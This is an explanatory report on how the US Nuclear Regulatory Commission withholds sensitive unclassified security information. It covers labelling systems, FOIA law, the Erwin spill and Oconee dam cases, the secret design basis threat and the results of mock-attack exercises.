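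The Inspector General recommended in January 2007 that the NRC review the library documents and adopt a consistent policy. Reyes (2007), in *Office of the Inspector General Investigation*, offered the commissioners five options, from leaving everything in place to trying to remove all the microfiche. They chose to leave everything in place. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko agreed reluctantly, calling the situation "a mess of our own making". Jaczko wrote that retrieving documents already on sale would only "feign protection", and that their availability suggested the NRC's definition of sensitive information might be too broad. This was the best argument in the dispute, because narrowing the definition offered a way to make the policy consistent without searching 80 libraries. When the NRC (2007) reported the decision to Gordon in May, it mentioned no plan to narrow the definition.

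### The objections of public-interest groups

Public-interest groups had objected from the start that the closures kept people out of decisions about their own safety. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS) told the NRC's chairman in 2001 that an "information blackout" threatened due process and the public's right to know. Lisa Gue of Public Citizen complained to the Oil & Gas Journal that even the calendar of public meetings had been removed. Some groups asked the NRC to suspend licensing and rulemaking until its website was back online.

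When Markey raised the same point in 2004, the NRC answered that proceedings would continue because many of the necessary documents were still available. It said it might extend the schedule in particular cases, and that people could telephone to request urgent documents. Telephone requests help people who know which document they need, but not those who would have found it by browsing.

Lochbaum doubted the stated reason for the second closure of ADAMS, and said in Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004) that officials had acted out of embarrassment. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because the inquiries that embarrassed the agency could also have alerted it to documents it had overlooked.

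UCS later objected in *Senseless Deprivation* that the NRC had withheld hundreds of fire protection documents that plant owners had not asked it to withhold and that its staff had not reviewed. The 2004 guidance provided for this. It made incoming documents on fire protection and emergency planning non-public by default, and staff reviewed them for release only on request, although Reyes expected most of them to contain nothing sensitive. This saves reviewers' time, but it keeps harmless documents secret until someone asks for them.

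### The guidance in 2026

The 2004 paper, SECY-04-0191, is still the NRC's published guidance for power reactors. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a web page last reviewed in January 2023 and still online in April 2026, refers readers to the paper and to a table of examples that the agency revises from time to time. In August 2026, the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* did not mark the November 2005 notice to reactor licensees as withdrawn. For nuclear materials, the current guidance is the NRC's *Control of Security-Related Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information* (2017).

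The NRC also still refers readers to the 2005 task force report on how screening relates to FOIA, but part of the report's legal analysis is out of date. The task force relied on a broad reading of FOIA's exemption for internal agency rules to withhold the NRC's own security analyses. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), so the NRC now needs a different exemption to withhold those analyses.

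## The spread of labels for sensitive but unclassified information

NRC staff often stamp "Official Use Only" on the papers they keep out of the public library. These papers are not classified and do not meet the test Congress set for Safeguards Information. The NRC created the label by its own policy, as part of a group it calls Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information, or SUNSI. According to the NRC's *Controlled Unclassified Information Program (CUI)*, the group also covers companies' financial secrets, personal details and investigations, so a reader cannot tell from the stamp alone whether a paper concerns security.

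### How the labels multiplied

Only 1,661 people in 19 agencies may decide for the first time that information is confidential, secret or top secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ISOO is the part of the National Archives that supervises how agencies control information. An official without this authority who thought a paper was sensitive could use one of the agency's own labels, which was easier than getting the paper classified.

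For *Information Sharing* (2006), GAO auditors surveyed 26 agencies and found 56 labels for sensitive but unclassified information, including two from the NRC, Safeguards Information and SUNSI. Sixteen of the labels belonged to a single agency. The Energy Department admitted that some of its staff still used unofficial labels, including "Protected Battery Information". Thirteen agencies used "For Official Use Only", with at least five different definitions. Most agencies did not limit who could apply a label, and most neither trained employees to apply labels nor checked the results.

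The CUI Task Force (2009), led by the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, reviewed the labels again three years later. It reported more than 107 separate systems of control in its summary and at least 130 in its main text. It also listed 117 markings in an appendix and described the list as partial, as FAS's *New Framework Proposed for “Sensitive” Govt Info* pointed out. The two inquiries counted different things, so the rise from 56 does not mean that the labels doubled in three years. The task force itself thought the problem was decades old, but some of the main security labels date from after 2001. Congress created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information in 2002, and the NRC wrote its rules for security-related information in 2004 and 2005.

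Both inquiries responded to agencies' failure to share what they knew before September 11, so they focused more on sharing information among officials than with the public. Eleven of the agencies in the GAO survey doubted that others would protect their information, which gave them a reason to share less of it. The CUI Task Force also considered the public, and concluded that poor training and oversight at many agencies led officials to protect too much information.

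### What each label rests on

Some labels are based on a statute with criteria that a court can apply, while others are based on little more than agency policy. The table compares the two NRC labels with three that other agencies use for infrastructure.

| Label | Legal basis | Harm test | Who applies it | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information (NRC) | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage | Authorised people at the NRC or a licensee | FOIA appeal and lawsuit, for agency records only |
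| Official Use Only, Security-Related Information (NRC) | NRC policy and section 2.390 of its regulations | Could reasonably be expected to be useful to terrorists | NRC staff, often at a company's request | FOIA appeal and lawsuit |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (Homeland Security) | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | None; the information must concern infrastructure security and not customarily be public | The department, after a company volunteers the information | FOIA lawsuit, though the statute exempts the information from release |
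| Sensitive Security Information (Homeland Security, Transportation) | Transportation security statutes | Disclosure would be detrimental to transportation security | The two departments; transport companies must also mark it | Petition to a federal court of appeals |
| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (energy regulators) | Federal Power Act, as amended in 2015 | Could be useful to someone planning an attack on infrastructure | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission or the Energy Department | Appeal within the agency, then a federal district court |

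Two of the statutes contain limits that would have mattered in the nuclear cases below. Congress has forbidden officials to use the transportation label to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. The electric infrastructure label expires after five years unless the agency renews it. Official Use Only has no statute of its own to impose either limit.

People who want to challenge a reactor licence can request papers marked SUNSI through a separate process. A Federal Register notice (2026) about a proposed pair of small reactors gave them 60 days to request a hearing but only 10 days to request the papers they might need to prepare their case.

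### One system to replace them

On 4 November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which created Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) as a single system for the executive branch. The task force had wanted CUI to cover anything that a statute, a regulation or an agency's own policy required officials to control. The order left out agency policy, so an agency can no longer create a category just by writing a memo. This restricts the NRC less than it might seem, because the NRC writes its own regulations and can cite section 2.390.

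In 2016 the National Archives published the detailed rule on how agencies mark, store, share and eventually release controlled unclassified information (CUI). The rule binds companies only indirectly, through agreements they sign with an agency, according to the NRC's *CUI Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the rule, the NRC would replace its Official Use Only stamps with CUI markings. Safeguards Information would get an extra marking but keep its stricter rules.

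The most useful change for outsiders may be that ISOO (2026) requires agencies to identify a date or event after which each piece of CUI no longer needs control. Agencies must also have a process for challenging a label, but the 2016 rule provides it for people already authorised to hold the information. A resident who has never seen the document still has to use FOIA.

The NRC has been slow to adopt the system. It issued a policy statement eleven years after the order (NRC, 2021) and a directive in December 2021. It then aimed to finish by the end of 2022, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expected a delay (*Sunset on SUNSI*, 2021). The NRC later moved the date to 1 November 2023, then dropped that date in April 2023.

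The NRC's main difficulty was sharing information with licensees, state regulators and tribes. Under the rule, outside organisations that keep controlled unclassified information on their computers must meet a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171, and some of them could not. The NRC has asked for more flexibility, according to its *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2026). It also had a reason to wait, because the White House began reviewing the whole system in 2022. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the review led many agencies to pause and produced no new policies through 2024.

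The NRC's *Current Regulatory Activities Under the Fuel Facilities Business Line* (2026) said in April 2026 that the plans "remain on hold", and in May the agency still had no new date. Yet ISOO, which relies on agencies to report their own status, lists the NRC as "Complete" for policy, physical security and computer security at the end of September 2024. The NRC had a written policy by then, but its staff were not yet following it, so an outsider can learn very little from the "Complete" status about which rules apply to a document.

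The NRC was still using the old markings in 2026. In February the agency's senior manager, King (2026), asked the commissioners to approve the plan to halve security inspection hours. The paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, was marked "Official Use Only, Sensitive Internal Information", although the NRC intended to publish all but one enclosure within ten working days. In June the NRC (2026) sent Congress its annual security report with the non-public inspection results marked "Official Use Only, Security-Related Information", with no stated end date for the restriction.

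On 2 September 2026 ISOO told all agencies that the 2010 order requires them to have a CUI programme, and withdrew its earlier notice about the White House review. ISOO (2026) also reminded them that the rule permits only three narrow kinds of waiver. The announcement removes one of the NRC's reasons for waiting, but licensees' computers remain a problem. Some nuclear organisations had already acted. For example, UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, had set 1 September as its date for replacing the Official Use Only label.

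### What a label means under the Freedom of Information Act

None of these labels is a legal reason to refuse a FOIA request. An agency must release a record unless one of the Act's nine exemptions covers it, and the NRC accepts that CUI adds no new exemption. The CUI Task Force found, however, that people sometimes mistake a marking for an independent ground for withholding documents from the public, Congress or the courts.

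Safeguards Information is exempt from disclosure because section 147 protects it, but no such statute covers Official Use Only information, so the NRC has to find another exemption for each record. For years it could use Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington interpreted those words broadly to cover internal records whose release might help someone break the law. Agencies came to use this interpretation to withhold security documents.

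The Supreme Court ended that practice in March 2011, in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, had asked for data and maps showing how far the effects of an explosion at a naval weapons depot there might reach. The Navy refused, arguing that the maps would help an attacker. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Exemption 2 covers only records on matters such as hiring, discipline and pay. Justice Elena Kagan acknowledged the Navy's security concerns but wrote that the government could classify such records, rely on another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. The Court did not decide whether a resident's need for such maps outweighs their use to an attacker.

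The NRC can still use other exemptions. Section 2.390 treats a licensee's physical protection information as commercial information, so the agency can withhold it under the exemption for business secrets. Another exemption, 7(F), covers law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington let a federal agency use it to withhold maps of the flooding that would follow if two dams on the Rio Grande failed. *Milner* therefore probably changed the NRC's legal arguments more than how much the public can read. It did, however, require the agency to show that a record is commercial or related to law enforcement, in addition to showing that an attacker might want it.

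### The uranium spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the Navy's reactors. The liquid ran into a glove box, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves, and then onto the floor. It contained enough uranium for an accidental chain reaction in either the glove box or a nearby lift pit. The NRC later told Congress that such a reaction would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill. No one was hurt, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*, but the plant stayed closed for seven months.

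A secret policy kept this from the public for 13 months. In May 2004 the Energy Department's Naval Reactors office sent the NRC a classified letter expressing concern that documents in the public library, taken together, could weaken the plant's security. That August, NRC staff began marking "Official Use Only" on all correspondence about naval work at the Erwin plant and at BWX Technologies in Virginia. They also removed 1,740 documents from the library, according to a July 2007 letter in the NRC's files from Representatives Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield. CBS News reported that even papers about the policy carried the label.

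The policy also took away a legal right, though nobody had decided that it should. In February 2007 the NRC changed the plant's licence to require safety improvements, and gave anyone affected 20 days to request a hearing. Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), citing the New York Times, reports that the notice of this right was in a document stamped Official Use Only, and nobody requested a hearing.

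The spill became public because the NRC had to include it in its annual report to Congress on serious events, published in April 2007. A local television station reported it on 8 May, according to the NRC press list *News re*, and the Associated Press revealed the secrecy policy the same month. In early July both parties' leaders on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the NRC. On 19 July the NRC (2007) published the licence order and announced that it did not identify current security issues, so it is hard to see why the agency had needed to hide the order for five months.

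NRC chairman Klein (2007) defended the original policy, telling the committee that the two plants handled material far more attractive to thieves than ordinary reactor fuel and that the Energy Department had given specific examples of risky documents. The accident papers described how workers handled the uranium inside the high-security area. Klein added that Tennessee's radiation officials had received the inspection report in June 2006 and that an NRC inspector had talked to the mayor of Erwin. But when the committee asked whether the NRC had considered the public's hearing rights in 2004, Klein conceded that it "did not explicitly address these issues".

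The security concern was real, and Barton and Whitfield agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive details. The mistake was to apply the label based on whom the work was for, so staff no longer had to ask what each document revealed. The commissioners abandoned the policy on 31 August 2007. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) records that it covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments by then. World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents* reported that reviewing them would take until at least May 2008.

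### The dam above the Oconee plant

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors and sits about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam, which Duke also owns. A five-foot wall protected the building that held the plant's last line of backup cooling equipment. A 1992 study had estimated that a dam failure would put more than 12 feet of water there. A flood that deep could disable the cooling for all three reactors.

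In August 2008 the NRC formally asked Duke how the plant would cope if the dam failed. NRC risk analysts, using the record of similar dams, put the chance of failure at nearly 3 in 10,000 a year, or about half a percent over 20 years. In June 2010 the agency got Duke to commit to temporary precautions while the company worked on a permanent solution. NRC staff marked much of this correspondence Official Use Only, Security-Related Information, so people living near the plant could not read the flood estimates or the arguments over how to deal with them.

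In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three of its reactors melted down. Four months later an NRC team led by the engineer Richard Perkins completed a report on the danger that dams posed to American plants. The NRC published it in March 2012 with passages blacked out. That September Perkins complained to the NRC's Inspector General that the agency had passed off safety information as security information to hide it from the public.

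Days later another NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, wrote to the agency's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, about Oconee and sent copies to members of Congress. The Huffington Post reported both complaints, and an uncensored copy of the Perkins report leaked in October. The Inspector General's office investigated Criscione for releasing the letter, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The NRC later released many of the Oconee documents in response to FOIA requests, and Duke strengthened the plant's flood defences.

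The NRC argued that details of a dam failure could help someone planning to cause one, and said it had consulted the agencies responsible for dams and homeland security about what to remove. It also said that the temporary precautions kept the plant safe in the meantime. The case for secrecy was stronger here than at Erwin. Knowing that the water would rise above the wall was enough to tell an attacker that destroying the dam might cause three meltdowns, and the NRC could not inform the plant's neighbours without making this public.

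But an earthquake or a hidden fault in the dam could cause the same flood without an attacker, and secrecy would not prevent that. The redactions also don't prove Perkins's charge of deliberate concealment, since officials who sincerely feared an attack would have blacked out the same passages. Under the NRC's screening guidance, staff could withhold information about a weakness until someone corrected it, so the longer Duke and the NRC argued about the flood, the longer they could keep the risk from people who might have pressed them to hurry.

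## A public rule with a secret standard inside it

At Erwin and Oconee, NRC staff withheld papers about particular plants. The design basis threat (DBT), by contrast, applies to every power reactor in the country. The regulation that sets it out, 10 CFR 73.1, is public, but licensees get the specifics from a secret document called the adversary characteristics document.

### What the public text leaves out

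The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that rewrote section 73.1 after September 11, describes attackers willing to "kill or be killed" who know enough to find the equipment they need to destroy. They may have active help from inside the plant, come by land or water, use incapacitating agents, and time a vehicle bomb to coincide with an assault. The rule also covers cyber attacks. Licensees must be able to defend against a single group or "multiple groups attacking through multiple entry points".

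The text does not give the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or the exact weapons and ammunition, so a reader cannot tell whether the guards have to stop four people or forty.

In some places the 2007 revision made the text less informative. The NRC deleted the old rule's phrases "several persons" and "small group" as too subjective, which was fair, but did not replace them with numbers. It also changed "up to and including" to "including" in the passage on weapons, so the weapons named there no longer mark an upper limit.

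According to the NRC, section 73.1 contains everything licensees must legally obey, and the adversary characteristics document is only guidance on how to comply. The agency can therefore revise the document after a periodic threat review without asking for public comment, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the published text. But nobody can design a barrier to stop a bomb of unspecified size, so in practice the guidance determines much of what a licensee has to build.

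Industry commenters were also uneasy about this. They asked the NRC to make the document formally part of the rule so that licensees would have a say when it changed. The NRC refused, partly because doing so might have exposed the document to public disclosure.

### The order of April 2003 and the lawsuit

On 29 April 2003 the NRC (2003) announced that it had changed the DBT through an order covering the country's 103 operating power reactors. The order took effect immediately, and the agency withheld the details as Safeguards Information. It had consulted "cleared stakeholders" from other federal agencies, state governments and industry.

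The NRC issued another order the same day to limit guards' working hours. It had developed that order in public, with comments from guards, licensees and citizen groups. So the agency could consult the public during its response to September 11, at least when an order contained no protected details.

Public Citizen (2003), a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group concerned with nuclear safety, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the DBT change. They argued that the NRC had rewritten a regulation and that federal law required it to give notice and take comments first. The orders allowed requests for a hearing, but the groups would have had to make one without being able to read the requirements. In *Litigation Report*, NRC solicitor Cordes (2003) told the commissioners that the agency had asked the court to dismiss the case because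 the groups had not requested a hearing.

Shortly before the argument on 10 September 2004, the NRC told the court that it would hold a public rulemaking after all. The judges put the case on hold a week later to see whether the agency kept its word, according to Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups’ Court Case Forces Nuclear Regulatory Commission to Conduct Public* (2004). The rulemaking made the lawsuit moot, so the court never decided whether the 2003 order was lawful.

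The groups had won a chance to comment on the threat, but plants were already preparing for it. The NRC published its proposal in November 2005, after Congress also ordered a revision and listed twelve factors for the agency to consider. In the final rule of March 2007, the NRC mostly wrote the general features of the order into the regulation.

### What an outsider can usefully say

Of the 919 comments on the proposal, about 820 called for barriers against aircraft, such as "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables around a plant's important buildings. So many requests for the same device suggest an organised campaign. But the campaigners could see that the proposed rule left out air attacks, so they had something definite to oppose.

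Commenters also got some of the wording changed without needing secret information. The proposal had described attackers operating as "one or more teams". Several commenters pointed out that a licensee could read the "or" as permission to prepare for one team and ignore several. The NRC did not accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it rewrote the passage so that licensees must prepare for both. Another commenter wanted the threat to include cyber attacks, and the NRC added them.

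Comments on the number of attackers had no visible effect. Some people wanted the rule to assume at least nineteen, to match September 11. The NRC disagreed, noting that one official report had treated the hijackings as four separate attacks while the FBI counted them as a single act by four teams. It added that it had analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks. Others asked for protection against up to two dozen attackers in several groups. The NRC replied that it "agrees partially" and pointed to its new wording on groups and entry points, an answer it could have given whether its secret number was five or twenty-five.

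The NRC argued that people could comment meaningfully on the attackers' numbers, weapons and explosives without seeing the secret details. People can propose a number of attackers and give their reasons, but they cannot find out whether the NRC has already adopted that number, or check the analysis behind a different one for mistakes. A comment period is useful largely because the agency has to answer objections with reasons, but the NRC's answer on the attackers' capabilities was that "the Commission believes they are appropriate".

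During the comment period, the NRC gave the draft adversary characteristics documents to licensees at the request of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. It also gave them to New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC said these recipients had clearance and a need to know, and that it neither received nor considered any non-public comments on the rule. Even so, the industry could decide what to say in public knowing the actual figures, which gave it an advantage over commenters who hadn't seen them.

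Secrecy also makes it hard to check the role of cost. The NRC is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, and it said it had not done so in writing the DBT rule. But it acknowledged that it might consider relative costs when deciding how licensees should comply, as described in the adversary characteristics documents and other guidance. An outsider cannot see where decisions about adequate protection end and decisions about compliance begin.

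### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court to challenge the 2007 rule, and New York State joined them. They objected mainly that the rule did not cover attacks from the air. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges upheld that exclusion in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). They accepted that the DBT should cover only attacks that a private force can reasonably be expected to defend against. They reasoned that an airliner is more like a missile than a truck, and that private guards have no anti-aircraft weapons. In their view, the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such an attack and on measures at the plant to limit the damage.

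The petitioners also objected that the NRC had relied on information the public could not see. Courts have sometimes faulted agencies for this, but the judges distinguished those cases because Congress had specifically allowed the NRC to protect Safeguards Information. All three judges agreed that the NRC may base a public rule partly on evidence that commenters could not examine, which makes this the most important part of the decision for public accountability.

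The NRC had cited its own engineering studies of selected plants as confirming that an aircraft attack was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to release harmful radioactivity. In a partial dissent, Judge Sidney Thomas objected that this "comforting conclusion" contradicted every study available in the court's record, including some the NRC had commissioned. Those studies found that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash.

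The NRC's newer studies may have been better than the ones in the record, but readers of the opinion can't compare the two. The majority did not have to decide which studies were right. It asked only whether the agency's conclusion was plausible, and found that it was.

The case also shows which parts of the standard a court is likely to review. The petitioners could challenge the exclusion of aircraft because the NRC had announced and explained it. They also complained that the NRC had never explained how it decides what a private force can handle, but the court accepted the agency's preference for flexibility over detailed criteria. The court did not examine the number of attackers or the size of the bomb.

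### A change in the public text

In 2026 the NRC set out to change both the published rules and the way it tests plants against the secret details. The security rule it proposed in June would define sabotage by a dose limit instead of by damage to the fuel. The limit is in the NRC's published licensing rules.

The NRC explains that some new reactors may not have a conventional core, so a goal based on core damage would not suit them, while a dose limit works for any design. The industry would gain flexibility and save money. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which includes many other changes, would save companies between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

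On the day the NRC announced the proposal, the Union of Concerned Scientists published *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), in which Lyman made the objection about Three Mile Island. The group also warned that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely solely on local police. Readers can check that warning against the proposal, which does allow this, but only with the commissioners' prior approval. The group praised a part of the proposal that would tighten protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels.

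NRC staff explained the proposal at an online public meeting on 13 July, as Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported.

Even here, part of the public text depends on the secret document. The proposal introduces the "achievable" target set, meaning equipment that the DBT attackers could disable and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the dose limit. A licensee that could show its plant had none, without counting on guards or operators to intervene, would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule. People can debate whether that exemption is wise, but to check whether a particular plant qualifies for it, they would have to know what the attackers are capable of.

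### A cap on the exercises

The other change concerns force-on-force exercises. In the February 2026 paper on security inspections, King told the commissioners that staff planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many features of the DBT a mock attack could combine. The method is modeled on a scoring matrix that the Energy Department uses for its own exercises. Staff did not ask the commissioners to approve the plan.

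Suppose, with invented numbers, that help from an insider counts for three points, a vehicle bomb for four and a second entry point for two, and that an exercise is limited to seven points. It could include any two of these but not all three. The DBT would stay the same, but exercises would no longer test the hardest combinations.

NRC staff want scenarios that are challenging but reasonable for a private force to defend against. They expect the cap to focus exercises on the features that intelligence suggests are most probable, and to reduce the artificial conditions of very complicated simulations. The industry expects it to make exercises more efficient, consistent and realistic. These aims are sensible, because a mock attack that can't be simulated properly is a poor test of the guards.

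The law requires the exercises to simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable", and King maintained that they still would. King also conceded that the cap could create "a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT". Whether that perception would be accurate depends on the points and the limit. A point system had come up in the open part of an earlier meeting between the NRC and NEI. But when the two met on 22 April to discuss the method NEI planned to submit, the NRC closed the meeting to the public.

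The NRC has a good reason to keep the scoring table secret, because the table would show attackers which combinations of DBT features the guards never face in an exercise. The NRC could still publish whether every feature appears in some exercise at each plant over a period of years, without revealing which features appear together. That would let outsiders judge how much the cap leaves out.

Public criticism has focused on the more visible plan for licensees to run the exercises themselves. Three days after the commissioners' vote in April, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compared the future exercises to professional wrestling but did not mention the cap.

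The NRC is also considering changes to the DBT itself. In October 2025 NEI sent it a letter, which the NRC lists as non-public, recommending revisions to the threat. Simonian's (2026) *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* records that NRC staff held the meeting to clarify the letter. The NRC (2026) scheduled another closed meeting for 4 June, with a wider group of cleared stakeholders.

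NRC's notice *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026) lists a third meeting for 15 July, two days after the public meeting on the security rule. The commissioners then voted unanimously to close their own 26 August meeting on "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat" because they expected to discuss classified information, according to NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026).

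The public can learn the dates and subjects of these meetings, but not what NEI recommended or what the staff proposed. Since 2007, the NRC has held that it does not need to ask for public comment when the commissioners change the number of attackers, as long as the new force still fits the wording of section 73.1.

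## What Congress and the public are told about mock attacks

Mock attacks test whether plants can defeat the design basis threat (DBT), whose strength is not public. The NRC has staged or observed these exercises since 1991, and a 2005 law requires it to report the results to Congress every year. It publishes national totals but withholds the results for individual plants. In April 2026 it also decided to stop labeling exercises as successes or failures.

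### The tests of the 1990s

The first programme, Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations, sent a small team from plant to plant. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Lyman counts 27 failures, a rate of 47 percent. That percentage came from a memo by David Orrik, an NRC security specialist who objected when the agency cancelled the programme. The Los Angeles Times made it public in *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998).

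The NRC described the same results more mildly. In May 1999 NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson told Representative Markey that the teams had found "weaknesses" at 27 plants, some of which had failed to keep mock attackers away from vital equipment. She also cautioned that losing a target would not necessarily mean a meltdown, because the drills stopped there and did not account for what operators might have done to save the core. If her account is right, 47 percent overstates how often the attackers reached vital equipment. But Jackson did not say at how many plants they reached it, and the reports were withheld as Safeguards Information, so outsiders could not work out a better figure.

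The results may also have made the plants look better defended than they were. Orrik said that to do well, plants had to use an average of 80 percent more people than their security plans called for. A pass therefore showed what a reinforced guard force could do, and the usual shift may have been less capable.

None of the 27 plants received a notice of violation, because the NRC judged that their guards had been keeping to their commitments. A plant could lose a mock attack without breaking a rule. Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach had explained in *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* (1998) that the NRC based enforcement solely on each plant's security plan, so most plants complied with their plans without necessarily being able to show that they could defeat the DBT.

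### What Congress asked for in 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the mock attacks, held every three years, a legal requirement by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The section also requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Each year, the NRC must report to the two congressional committees, "in classified form and unclassified form", on "the results of each security response evaluation" and any relevant corrective action the licensee took.

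Congress asked for the result of every evaluation. The NRC provides the results in a non-public enclosure and puts only the totals in the public one. Section 170D allows this because it requires an unclassified report but does not require that the report be public. For 2025, the NRC told Congress that it had no classified information to report, but it withheld the details of that year's exercises under its own weaker label, Official Use Only.

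The leaders of the two committees and of three subcommittees received the report, with a request to share its non-public enclosure only with people who had a need to know. A senator who learned from the enclosure that a plant in their state had failed a mock attack exercise could press the NRC for an explanation, but would have to disregard the request to tell constituents.

The NRC sent Congress its report on 2025 on 16 June 2026 and released the public part on 24 June, according to its *Letter to the Honorable Shelley Moore Capito* (2026). A plant's failure in a mock attack in January 2025 would therefore have appeared in the public totals about 17 months later, without the plant's name.

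### The results

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory. It planned two exercises at each. Bad weather prevented two of them and the government shutdown a third, which left 33. The NRC sorted the outcomes into four categories:

- **Effective**: the guards protected the target set, the group of equipment and operator actions that the attackers had to defeat.
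- **Marginal**: the guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers simulated the loss of the rest before the guards stopped them.
- **Indeterminate**: something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors could not determine the outcome.
- **Ineffective**: the attackers simulated destroying or disabling the whole target set.

The last definition comes from the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual. In an ineffective exercise, the mock attackers do enough that, in a real attack, the core would probably be badly damaged or the spent fuel exposed unless the operators took extraordinary action. The report to Congress describes such an exercise much more vaguely, as one in which the licensee "did not demonstrate effective implementation of its protective strategy". A legislator who read only that might think the failure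 was a procedural lapse.

The latest complete three-year cycle ran from 2023 to 2025. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 and for 2024.

| Year | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
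| Total | 106 | 97 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated all eight as Green findings, its lowest level of significance.

### What the totals can show

Two failures in 33 exercises is 6 percent, but the sample is small. If the exercises are independent, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 20 percent, so the 2025 figures alone can't distinguish a very reliable industry from one whose guards lose a fifth of the time. The whole cycle gives a more precise estimate of about 3 percent, based on three failures in 106 exercises, with an interval from about 0.6 to 8 percent.

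The two exercises at each site are not really independent, because they tested the same security plan and largely the same guard force. A weakness that lost the first could also lose the second, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. The NRC also included the result of a repeat inspection among the effective exercises for 2023. A plant that fails, corrects the fault and then passes adds one failure and one success to the totals, even though its guards lost the only test they took before the correction.

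The NRC does not spell out that all eight failures happened at power plants, but readers can infer it from the failures' Green ratings. Only power plants receive colour ratings, because the NRC grades violations at the fuel factories on a different scale.

This allows a rough comparison with the 1990s. The NRC inspected power plants 53 times in the 2023–2025 cycle, and at most three of those inspections, or about 6 percent, included a failure. Even if the 1998 figure of 47 percent is too high, the failure rate has fallen a lot. NRC staff say that plants have substantially improved security over two decades and that exercises now expose fewer weaknesses. Better guards are probably part of the explanation. But the NRC has also rewritten the DBT and redesigned the exercises since then, and outsiders who can't see the scenarios can't tell how much of the fall is due to better guards and how much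 to a different test.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity* discusses an earlier set of results, with one failure and 64 successes, and gives reasons for both optimism and concern. The successes were evidence of robust security, and the failure let the plant correct its weaknesses before a real attack. But the owner knew the date and time of the exercise more than a month ahead, a warning that real attackers would not give.

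### What the totals hide

The public cannot tell whether the two failures in 2025 happened at one plant or two, because the table's entry would be the same either way. One plant may have lost both its exercises because its guards were too slow to reach their positions, or two plants may each have lost once to an unusually difficult attack that they have since prepared for. The first possibility would worry the plant's neighbours much more.

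The NRC's account of the 2025 exercises names one plant, River Bend, whose inspection was delayed until 2026 by the shutdown and an unplanned outage. Residents can therefore learn that a plant was tested late, but not whether a particular plant failed.

The totals also leave out what went wrong. A failure could come from a badly placed barrier, a radio that did not work or a plan with too few guards. An understaffed plan would be expensive to correct and might affect other plants owned by the same company.

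The public also cannot tell how hard the scenarios were. NRC inspectors write each scenario, the mock attackers develop it into a detailed mission, and the licensee's planners receive the mission before the exercise so they can prepare the simulation. In the same two weeks, the licensee can object to anything it thinks is unrealistic or beyond the DBT. Some objections will be justified, since the NRC is not supposed to test guards against more than the DBT. But the totals do not show how often the inspectors accepted an objection, or whether an easier scenario turned a likely failure into a success.

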